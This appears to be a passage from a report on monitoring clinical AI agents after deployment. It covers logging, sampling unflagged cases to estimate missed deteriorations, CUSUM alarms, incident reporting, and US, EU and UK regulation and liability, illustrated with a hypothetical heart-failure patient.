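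The effect of missing data is better documented. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) followed BEACON, a risk model (not a language model) that warns of failing circulation or breathing in intensive care at the University Hospital of Bern. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, its average risk estimate was 0.18 when the last laboratory measurement was less than two hours old, and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor could mistake the falling score for improvement when the real reason was that nobody had tested the patient's blood recently. An earlier test on past data had found only a minor effect because it excluded the moments when key measurements were missing.

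An overall average can also hide a problem in a small group. Noori and colleagues logged 2.9 million predictions of missed appointments at Mount Sinai, a health system in New York. For evening appointments, the model predicted that 31.7% of patients would miss their appointment, but 58.5% missed it. These appointments made up only 0.07% of the predictions, so they barely affected the overall results. A clinic that takes on dialysis patients should therefore count the agent's errors on those patients separately.

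### What the log must contain

To explain a missed case, investigators have to reconstruct what information the agent had and what it did at the time. Rerunning the case isn't enough, because the patient's record may have changed, the supplier may have retired the model, and even the same model can produce a different output on a second run.

Noori and colleagues propose a logging standard, MedLog, that creates a record with nine fields each time a model runs. For Mrs. Alder's reading, the fields might contain the following:

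| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Header | Run number, and the times when the run started and each item arrived |
| Model | Exact version of the language model |
| User | The program or person that started the run |
| Target | Mrs. Alder's identifier |
| Inputs | The agent's full instructions and the weight of 71.0 kg |
| Internal artifacts | Every tool call and reply, including errors and empty replies, and the agent's reasoning |
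| Outputs | The urgency level and the message to the nurse |
| Outcomes | Any treatment or hospital stay that followed |
| Feedback | Whether the nurse agreed |

MedLog saves the first part of the record when a run starts, so even a crashed run leaves a partial record. The clinic should also compare the number of readings received with the number of verdicts. If 10,000 readings arrive and the log holds 9,940 verdicts, the agent never judged the other 60, and nobody should treat them as "not an issue". If the nurse's inbox returned a receipt for each alert, a missing receipt would identify an alert that the agent sent but nobody received.

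MedLog can store a pointer to large inputs such as scans instead of a copy. A medication list may change later, so the log needs a copy of the version the agent saw. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) also recommends synchronizing the entries' timestamps so that staff can check whether a decision used the right data at the right moment.

Full logs take up storage and contain private information. Noori and colleagues suggest that hospitals could keep detailed traces for a random sample of runs, or only for runs that look risky. Keeping only risky-looking runs would be a serious problem for a monitoring agent, because a missed emergency usually looks like a routine "not an issue" run and the software would discard the details that staff need later. A clinic should keep full traces of unflagged cases at least until it knows what happened to the patients.

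### Looking for misses among unflagged readings

A log helps to explain a miss only after someone has found it. Suppose an agent checks 10,000 readings and flags 3,000 of them. Nurses open every alert and find that 1,500 were correct, so the positive predictive value is 50%. Nobody looks at the other 7,000 readings, but 15 misses surface by themselves, for instance when a patient turns up in hospital. If the clinic counts only those, the agent's sensitivity appears to be

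1,500 / (1,500 + 15) ≈ 99%.

The clinic then picks 350 of the 7,000 unflagged readings at random, and clinicians review them. They find 7 misses, or 2%. If the same share holds for all 7,000, there are about 140 misses, and the sensitivity is

1,500 / (1,500 + 140) ≈ 91%.

On this estimate, about eight misses stayed hidden for each one that surfaced. But the estimate is based on only seven misses, so the share of misses among unflagged readings could plausibly be from 0.8% to 4.1% (95% confidence interval). That range corresponds to between 57 and 286 misses and a sensitivity of roughly 84% to 96%, which is clearly below 99% even at the upper end.

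The range covers only sampling error, and reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly decide that 1% of the harmless readings needed action, they will add three or four false misses to the seven real ones. A second clinician should therefore check each apparent miss. The reviewers also shouldn't know the agent's verdicts, so the clinic should mix some flagged readings into the sample.

The clinic can get more from 350 reviews if it samples suspicious readings more heavily. Suppose that simple fixed limits would have raised an alarm for 1,000 of the 7,000 unflagged readings, and that these 1,000 contain 100 of the 140 misses. The clinic reviews a random 175 of them and a random 175 of the other 6,000. On average, it will find about 19 misses, compared with 7 if it sampled all 7,000 evenly, which gives staff more examples to learn from. To estimate the total, the clinic counts each miss from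 the suspicious group as 1,000/175 ≈ 5.7 misses and each one from the other group as 6,000/175 ≈ 34. This estimate is about as precise as one from 510 reviews drawn evenly from all 7,000 readings.

An LLM judge could replace the fixed limits for picking out the suspicious group. With either method, clinicians still have to review a sample of the remaining cases, or they will never find the 40 misses that neither the agent nor the second check flagged.

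Voluntary feedback is a poor substitute for sampling. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a Stanford system that lets clinicians ask a language model about a patient's record. Only about 5% of users rate its answers, and two-thirds of those ratings are positive. The team also checked 719 summaries from a 10% sample of conversations against the patients' records and found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, although half of the summaries had one or none. These were errors in summaries, not missed emergencies, but the ratings alone would have given little idea of how common they were.

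### When outcomes arrive late or never happen

Clinicians' time is expensive, so a clinic might prefer to score verdicts by which patients later go to hospital. If it counts hospital stays within 30 days, it needs a month to finish scoring today's verdicts, and longer if other hospitals send their records late. At 1,000 readings a day, a new fault could affect 30,000 readings in that time.

As in testing, a correct alert can prevent the outcome that would have confirmed it. In the example, suppose that each reading comes from a different patient, and that all 1,640 patients who needed action would have gone to hospital without help. The system flags 1,500 of them, and nurses responding to the alerts keep half of those 1,500 at home. Hospital stays then confirm only 750 of the 3,000 alerts, so the positive predictive value appears to be 25% instead of 50%. Sensitivity appears to be 750 / (750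 + 140), or 84%, instead of 91%. If the nurses improve and keep 80% of the 1,500 at home, sensitivity appears to be 68%.

An engineer who trusted these figures might replace an agent that was working well. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which this effect made successful models appear to get worse. Monitoring that accounts for the effect could avoid harmful retraining.

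The main remedies have different weaknesses:

| Remedy | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt review | Clinicians judge a sample of cases within days | It takes staff time, and clinicians disagree |
| Untreated patients only | The clinic compares predictions with outcomes where nobody intervened | Few high-risk patients go untreated |
| Reweighting | Untreated patients count for more if they resemble treated ones | It requires a good estimate of each patient's chance of treatment |
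| Random withholding | Chance decides which alerts stay hidden | It is unethical if the patient may be in danger |

In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) examined these problems for trained risk scores. They recommend checking whether untreated patients with the same score still have the same outcomes as before. They advise against measuring the score's overall accuracy among untreated patients, because the mix of these patients changes as staff learn to trust the score.

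This works if, among patients with the same score and recorded characteristics, the decision to treat doesn't depend on anything else that affects the outcome. It also works if there are such hidden influences but the bias they cause stays constant over time. Reweighting is less reliable because the hospital would have to predict how staff's trust will change. The weights also become extremely large when nearly all high-risk patients receive treatment.

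Doctors who trust a model too much can delay the discovery of a fault in it. Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the fault mostly affected high-risk patients, it took much longer to detect, because few of them went untreated. Trust made little difference when the fault affected low-risk patients just as much.

For a monitoring agent, reviewing cases promptly is probably the best way to count misses. It gives an answer within days, and no alert from the agent can have changed the care of unflagged patients. Later outcomes can help check the reviewers' judgments. Feng and colleagues' method is harder to apply because the agent's four urgency levels are a much cruder basis for comparing patients than a risk score. Random withholding might be acceptable for some cases in the "monitor" category, which can wait up to 14 days, but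 would be hard to justify for emergencies.

In shadow mode, a model runs on live patient data but clinicians don't see its predictions, so the predictions can't alter the outcomes they are checked against. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023) used shadow mode at Amsterdam University Medical Centers to track a model that predicts the results of blood cultures, which are tests for bacteria in the blood (*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*). The model maintained an area under the curve of 0.76, according to *Appropriate use of blood cultures in the emergency department through machine learning*.

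### Detecting a rise in misses

Even with good labels, error counts vary by chance. If 2% of unflagged readings are misses, most samples of 350 unflagged readings will contain between 2 and 12 misses. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, describes a COVID-19 model whose AUROC was about 0.70 over 19 weeks but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 in individual quarters of that period. A clinic would waste a lot of effort investigating every bad week, but waiting for an annual total would leave patients at risk.

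A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence one case at a time. After each review, the clinic updates a running score *S*:

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + *w*).

Let *p*₀ be the normal share of misses among reviewed unflagged readings, and *p*₁ the higher share that the clinic wants to detect. The weight *w* is

- ln(*p*₁ / *p*₀) if the reading was a miss
- ln((1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)) if it wasn't.

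To detect a rise from 2% to 4%, *w* is ln(0.04/0.02) = +0.693 for a miss and ln(0.96/0.98) = −0.021 for any other reading. A miss adds a lot because it is twice as likely at the higher rate. Any other reading is almost equally likely at both rates, so it takes about 34 of them to cancel one miss.

A short run might go like this:

1. *S* starts at 0. The first ten readings are harmless, so *S* stays at 0.
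2. The next reading is a miss, and *S* rises to 0.693.
3. Twenty harmless readings bring *S* down to 0.281.
4. A second miss raises *S* to 0.974.
5. Ten harmless readings lower *S* to 0.768, and a third miss raises it to 1.461.

Because *S* can't fall below zero, a long good period doesn't build up credit that would hide a later problem.

The clinic raises an alarm when *S* reaches a limit chosen in advance. A lower limit detects a real rise sooner but causes more false alarms. The table gives approximate averages for a service that takes 1,000 readings a day and reviews 35 of the unflagged ones.

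| Alarm limit | Until a false alarm, if the rate stays at 2% | Until an alarm, if the rate is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,300 reviews (3 months) | 290 reviews (8 days) |
| 4 | 10,000 reviews (9 months) | 410 reviews (12 days) |
| 5 | 28,500 reviews (over 2 years) | 530 reviews (15 days) |

If the agent leaves 700 readings a day unflagged, a rise in the miss rate from 2% to 4% means 14 extra misses a day. With an alarm limit of 4, about 160 extra misses occur before the alarm. A limit of 3 would avoid about 50 of them but cause three times as many false alarms. The lower limit is probably worthwhile if staff can investigate an alarm in an afternoon. A clinic can check the figures for its own service by simulating thousands of runs at each miss rate.

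The chart depends on a good estimate of the normal rate, which the sample of 350 left uncertain. If the agent's normal rate is really 3%, a chart built for 2% with a limit of 4 would raise a false alarm about once a month. Feng and colleagues' version of CUSUM adjusts the limit as the estimate improves, but still raised too many false alarms in simulations with little baseline data. The formula also assumes that reviews are independent. An agent may miss the same patient every morning, so the clinic should avoid sampling several readings from one person in a short period.

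Noori and colleagues used a CUSUM on BEACON to track the difference in AUROC between men and women. In early February 2026 it reached 0.231, just above the warning limit of 0.225, then fell. They attribute the spike to small numbers of patients in some of the 18-day periods, not to a lasting change.

Some faults show up sooner in data that need no labels, such as the share of readings flagged or the number of empty replies. If the agent flags 30% of readings on Monday and 15% on Tuesday, someone should investigate immediately. But a change in the data may not affect the agent's accuracy, which can also fall while the data look normal. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends separate statistical tests for changes in data and for losses in performance.

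### After an alarm

An alarm may be due to chance or stricter reviewers, so staff need to find the cause before they make permanent changes. A reasonable order is:

1. *Protect patients.* If the misses include emergencies, switch to the fallback of fixed limits at once.
2. *Check the misses.* A second clinician confirms them and looks for repeated readings from one patient.
3. *Date the change.* The last time that *S* was at zero gives a rough estimate. Staff compare prompts, model versions and tool replies from before and after it.
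4. *Test the agent on saved cases.* These are old cases for which clinicians have already agreed on the answers.
5. *Go back for missed patients.* Clinicians review unflagged readings since the change, starting with the most suspicious, and call anyone who still needs help. A serious miss may also require a report outside the clinic.

Stanford saves cases for each task that ChatEHR performs automatically. Shah and colleagues rerun them whenever a supplier updates or retires a model. They also periodically fetch some of the patients' data again and compare it with the original. If the new data differ, the data feed or the coding is the likely cause. If the data match but the answers have changed, the model or the prompt is the more likely cause. Because a supplier may change a model without notice, a clinic should also run its saved cases on a regular schedule.

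*Rollback* means restoring the last version of the prompt, model or software that worked. It is quick, but it helps only if a change to the agent caused the problem. A clinic can't roll back the laboratory's new potassium code, for example. The supplier may also have withdrawn the old model. To keep rollback possible, the clinic should save every version of the prompt and agree with the supplier on a period when both the old and new models remain available.

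The *fallback* needs enough staff because, at the rates in Kim and colleagues' study, switching from the agent to fixed limits would add more than 200 alerts a day for a service with 1,000 daily readings. Kellogg and colleagues also warn that staff who rely on a language model can lose the skills they need when it goes offline. They suggest regular practice without AI, which for this clinic could mean running one shift a month on the fallback.

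Retraining or adjusting a model can cause new errors. El Arab and colleagues' review of reviews found that no single updating method worked best everywhere. It also reports that a model may learn from distorted data if engineers retrain it on patients whose care it has already influenced, and that tuning a model for one hospital may make it worse at others. An updated agent therefore needs the same tests as a new one.

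Monitoring happens reliably only if someone is responsible for it. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford's rule that each monitoring plan must state what to measure, when to review it, who must act on a change and what they should do. The health-quality organization IHI reports that some organizations share responsibility for each model among a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT specialist.

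### What hospitals do in practice

Few published studies cover monitoring in live care. El Arab and colleagues screened 628 records for their July 2026 review and included 18 studies. Only some of these followed systems in routine use, mostly in radiology and in rich countries. They found no trials that tested whether monitoring improves outcomes. They classed the language-model studies in the review as tests before deployment, so the review has no direct evidence on monitoring such models in live care.

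The concentration in radiology makes sense because a radiologist normally reads every scan, including those the software didn't flag, so each case gets a label without extra work. Nobody routinely reviews unflagged weight readings that patients take at home.

The May review of reviews cites an older review of 39 sources on monitoring clinical AI. Only nine of the sources described methods that anyone had tested or used in a clinic. Three addressed fairness between groups of patients, and one of these described actual use.

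Surveys suggest that many hospitals monitor AI after deployment, but few do so continuously. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that 58.1% of US hospitals in a national sample monitored AI after launch in 2024, and that most of these lacked continuous drift detection. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Even in radiology, most tools in use lack robust monitoring, according to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026).

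At Stanford, clinicians agreed with an automated task on 81% of the patients it flagged as possibly suitable for hospice care and 77.9% of those it flagged for shared care by surgeons and other doctors. Correct flags often led to no further action. Only 20% of the confirmed hospice candidates were referred to inpatient hospice, and half of the confirmed candidates for shared care were seen by that service. Both agreement rates cover flagged patients only, so they don't measure how many suitable patients the task missed. Rerunning saved cases can reveal misses, but only in cases like those the team saved.

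In the Bern log, Noori and colleagues found that 16.5% of BEACON's alarms came within an hour of admission, at about the same rate in patients who later developed organ failure as in those who stayed stable. So the hospital stopped sending those alarms to physicians, who are usually at the bedside then anyway. In San Diego, the team logged 3,766 calls to a language model that helps to complete sepsis quality reports. Repeated answers agreed 95.4% of the time, and there was no sign of data shift between months, but three months is a short time to look for drift.

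The July review describes two other programmes. Mayo Clinic tracks failures in its radiology software, such as scans that never reach the right model, and has responded by changing routing rules and replacing a model. A service that assesses skin lesions looks for misses more directly, by having consultants give a second reading and staff track patients who come back with the same problem. This second programme is the closest published example to the sampling described above, although it concerns images and not a monitoring agent.

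Other health systems are still deciding what to measure. UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring* describes a programme for AI across a whole health system. The programme used AI scribes to pilot its process for choosing measures. IHI says that most health systems don't yet have the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring. However, reviewing a sample of 35 unflagged readings a day, at five minutes each, would take about three hours, far less than responding to the alerts.

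## Incident reporting and legal duties

A clinic that checks a sample of the readings its AI agent didn't flag will find some of the agent's misses. Others become known only after a patient is harmed, and other clinics can learn from them only if someone reports them.

Suppose the agent rated Mrs. Alder's weight of 71.0 kg "not an issue". Three days later an ambulance takes her to hospital, struggling to breathe, and she spends a week on a ward. The miss might then travel like this:

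| Place | What has to happen | Why the report may stop there |
|---|---|---|
| Ward | Someone asks why nobody acted on her weight gain | Heart failure often gets worse, and staff may not know that an agent was monitoring her |
| Hospital safety team | Staff get the agent's log and find the error | The log belongs to the clinic or the developer |
| Developer | Engineers confirm the miss and decide whether they must report it | They may blame a late discharge summary |
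| Reporting network | Someone sends in a report | Reporting is voluntary |
| Regulator | Officials connect the case with similar ones | The software may not count as a medical device |

The hospital can also write directly to the network or the regulator. But if a report follows the whole route and, hypothetically, each of the first four places passes on half of the misses it learns of, only one in sixteen would reach the regulator. A small number of reports is therefore poor evidence that an agent is safe.

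### Why a miss rarely looks like an AI incident

If the agent had ordered ten times the right dose of furosemide, the record would show the order with its time and source. When the agent misses a deterioration, the ward doctor finds a 79-year-old woman with heart failure whose diuretic was recently halved. That history explains her condition well enough that the doctor has no reason to suspect the software.

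To recognize an AI incident, the doctor has to know that an agent received the weight and judge that an alert would have changed what happened. That judgment is often uncertain, because a nurse might have responded slowly or the extra furosemide might not have worked.

Regulators recognize this type of error. In their March 2026 FDA slides, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) define automation bias to include failing to act because the software gave no prompt. Staff may still be reluctant to report it, because a nurse who reports the agent's miss also reveals that she didn't look at the patient herself. 24x7's *AI in Diagnosis, Rural Care Gaps, Preventable Diseases Lead ECRI's 2026 Patient* describes a culture of blame in health care that can discourage staff from reporting safety concerns.

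### ECRI's reporting network

ECRI, a US patient safety nonprofit, has collected reports of problems with medical devices since 1972. In August 2026 it extended its Problem Reporting Network to AI. ECRI invites health care providers, health systems and clinicians to report suspected errors, malfunctions, wrong outputs and unsafe behaviour by AI tools, including errors caught before they reached a patient. The service is free and confidential. It covers AI tools as well as AI-enabled devices, so a clinic can report a problem without first working out whether the software legally counts as a medical device.

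ECRI's clinicians and engineers sort and investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI issues a hazard report with recommendations to manufacturers, providers and regulators. Reporting to ECRI doesn't replace legally required reports, and ECRI asks organizations to file those too.

Its announcement doesn't list the technical details a reporter should supply. When an agent misses a patient's decline, its log would be the most useful item to include. Without the log, investigators could confirm that Mrs. Alder got worse but not whether the agent ever accessed her discharge summary.

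ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is small and doesn't measure error rates, but it suggests that even people whose job is to know about such errors are often unsure whether they have encountered one.

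By November 2026 the network had begun to receive reports about AI, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. He gave no timetable and was still looking for hospitals to take part.

### What existing reports and recalls can show

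Reports to the FDA about AI-enabled devices often contain too little detail to establish whether the AI was involved in the reported problem. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley, Krevat and colleagues, 2024) examined 429 such reports. It classed 108 (25%) as potentially related to the AI and 148 (34%) as having too little information to tell.

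*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 authorized AI devices (6%) to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. A recall can be as mild as a software correction, so the 60 devices didn't necessarily all leave the market.

Neither count can give an error rate, because nobody knows how many times clinicians used the devices or how many failures went unreported. Most authorized AI devices analyze medical images, so the counts also provide little information about monitoring agents.

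### Which monitoring software the FDA regulates

US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its final guidance from January, explains how the agency reads the exclusion. Software must meet all four of these criteria to qualify:

1. It doesn't process medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or signals or patterns from sensors.
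2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a discharge summary or a guideline.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations and doesn't replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Mrs. Alder's agent would almost certainly be classed as a device. Faruq and Deoras give the example of software that predicts hospital stays for heart failure from daily heart rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure. They class it as a device under the third and fourth criteria because it gives a specific output and supports an urgent decision. Software that detects sepsis from a patient's record and sends an alert is a device for the same reasons.

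How often the data arrives also matters. Faruq and Deoras do not say the heart failure software fails the first criterion, but they say software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings does, because repeated measurements form a pattern. FDA (2026) acknowledges a continuum between a single measurement and continuous sampling, so some products will be hard to classify.

The fourth criterion is a poor fit for cases where the agent issues no alert. A nurse can review the reasons for an alert, but if the agent doesn't flag a patient, she has no recommendation to review.

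FDA guidance describes the agency's current thinking and isn't binding by itself. Practice has also moved ahead of authorization. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI, the kind that includes language models. But *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from the consultancy Innolitics, describes an UpDoc product, cleared in December 2025, in which a language model handles the conversation and a fixed protocol makes the decisions. The accounts may differ only over whether such a hybrid counts as a generative AI device.

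Some companies avoid FDA regulation by making only administrative tools. A lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive described most generative AI products as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Other companies have joined TEMPO, an FDA pilot that lets them collect data from real use without prior authorization.

### Who must report in the United States

If the agent is a device, the FDA's medical device reporting regulation (Part 803) sets these duties:

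| Who | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again, to the FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
| Hospital, nursing home or outpatient treatment centre | Deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, serious injuries to the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Physician's office or individual clinician | Nothing, but they may report voluntarily | None |

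Mrs. Alder's case could go unreported for several reasons. If her clinic counts as a physician's office, it has no duty to report. The hospital that admitted her must report only if it learns that a device may have contributed to her harm. Her week on the ward doesn't automatically count as a serious injury, because the harm must be life-threatening or permanent, or need treatment to prevent permanent damage.

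The regulation defines a malfunction as a failure to meet the device's specifications or perform as intended. A developer whose labelling states a sensitivity of 90% could argue that a single missed emergency that caused no harm is not a malfunction, because the agent is expected to miss one in ten. The developer must still report a death or serious injury if the device may have contributed to it, whether or not the device malfunctioned.

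### Approving a system whose model changes

The FDA usually judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. Most AI devices are in the moderate-risk class and reach the market after their manufacturers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing product. Later changes often require another submission.

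A manufacturer can avoid some of these submissions with a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test each one, and why the benefits outweigh the risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, changes within it need no new submission. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, before Congress wrote them into law, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

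Such a plan could cover a new laboratory code in Mrs. Alder's agent. It is less suited to an outside supplier replacing the language model, since the manufacturer can't describe how a model that doesn't exist yet will behave. Freezing the old version keeps the original evidence relevant, but only until the supplier withdraws that version. The manufacturer may also know little about how the supplier trained the model, a concern that the Norwegian Directorate of Health lists in its account of the FDA's thinking.

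The FDA raised these problems in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. Its approach would rank each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Manufacturers would have to evaluate the finished product, not just the underlying model. Model developers could voluntarily give the FDA confidential files about their models. The law firm Covington finds no separate framework for agents in the paper.

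Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the FDA is considering the harm from both missed cases and needless escalation when software decides whether a patient needs more urgent care.

The paper's most contested idea is to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics supports this because a study before launch measures only one version in one population, while monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. Innolitics sells regulatory services to device companies, which would save money under such a policy. Lenz (2026) says in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has suggested similar trade-offs but has been reluctant to make them, and that the new monitoring duties may require new legal powers. Current quality rules call for retesting when the design changes, but a generative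 system's performance can drift without any distinct change.

The trade is reasonable only if monitoring can find misses. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists three options from the paper: repeating benchmark tests, having clinicians review a sample of cases, and watching for drift. Clinician review is the most likely to find new misses, provided the sample includes patients the agent didn't flag.

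### European and British rules

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) already covers monitoring software. Software that monitors vital signs whose changes could put a patient in immediate danger belongs to class IIb, the second-highest risk class, and needs a certificate from an independent assessment body. Manufacturers must keep collecting performance data after sale and report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, or 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health. Serious incidents include those that led to harm indirectly, so the rule covers a failure to detect a patient's decline more clearly than a rule about direct injury would.

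The EU's AI Act (2024/1689) adds duties for high-risk AI, a category that includes medical devices that need such a certificate:

- *Logging.* The system must record events automatically.
- *Human oversight.* People must be able to interpret, override and stop the system, and its design must help them stay aware of automation bias.
- *Monitoring after sale.* The provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life.
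- *Duties of the user.* A hospital must give oversight to trained people with the authority to act, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

These high-risk duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The Act as passed in 2024 would apply them from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028. A further proposal in December 2025 would change how the Act applies to medical devices, so the duties themselves may also change.

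Great Britain strengthened its rules on monitoring devices after sale in June 2025, but it has no settled rule for generative AI. In October 2026, British and US regulators were still discussing how to develop one, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

### Who is responsible when a clinician relied on the agent

No single US rule determines when a clinician is liable for harm involving an AI agent. A court would normally ask whether the clinician acted as a reasonable professional would have, and reasonable care may come to include using AI. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) reports that AI is spreading faster than the law is adapting.

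Legal responsibility depends heavily on how the error happened. If the nurse received an alert with the false discharge weight of 70.0 kg and did nothing, a lawyer could argue that she should have opened the discharge summary, which takes seconds. If she received no alert, and the clinic had told her to respond only to alerts, she would be much harder to fault. Attention would shift to the clinic, which chose the agent and decided whether anyone would check unflagged patients, and to the developer, whose agent didn't request the summary.

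Doctors' organizations want the law to reflect this division. The American Medical Association (AMA) published a brief in October 2026 that gives physicians, developers and health systems separate responsibilities. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and harm to patients when much of the technology is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The AMA has an interest here, since it has also asked the government to limit physicians' liability for AI errors. Not every doctor goes as far. A speaker on an AMA panel said physicians are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes" (Medical Economics, *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*).

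Hospitals and manufacturers stress different risks. The American Hospital Association asked the FDA to focus post-deployment oversight on higher-risk devices and to address hospitals' limited resources, according to 24x7. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports ranking products by how independently they operate and how serious the consequences could be, but warns that poorly calibrated rules could delay useful tools (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the device industry group AdvaMed considers the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wants updated approval routes. RAPS reported that panel members at an FDA advisory meeting were divided over whether manufacturers or health systems were responsible.

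Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working and that hospitals should vet and use them responsibly. This split makes sense for Mrs. Alder's agent, because only the developer can repair the model and only the clinic can see what happens to its patients. Schabacker adds that, before introducing a tool, a hospital should decide who has the authority to intervene.

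Contracts can override such a division of liability. An indemnification clause may require a hospital to pay a vendor's legal costs even when the vendor's software was at fault. The AMA's brief targets these clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will make claims against developers easier. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. An injured patient has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a defect or its link to the harm if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects caused by updates they control. Mrs. Alder's lawyer would still want the agent's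 log to find out whether the discharge summary was missing, unread or ignored.
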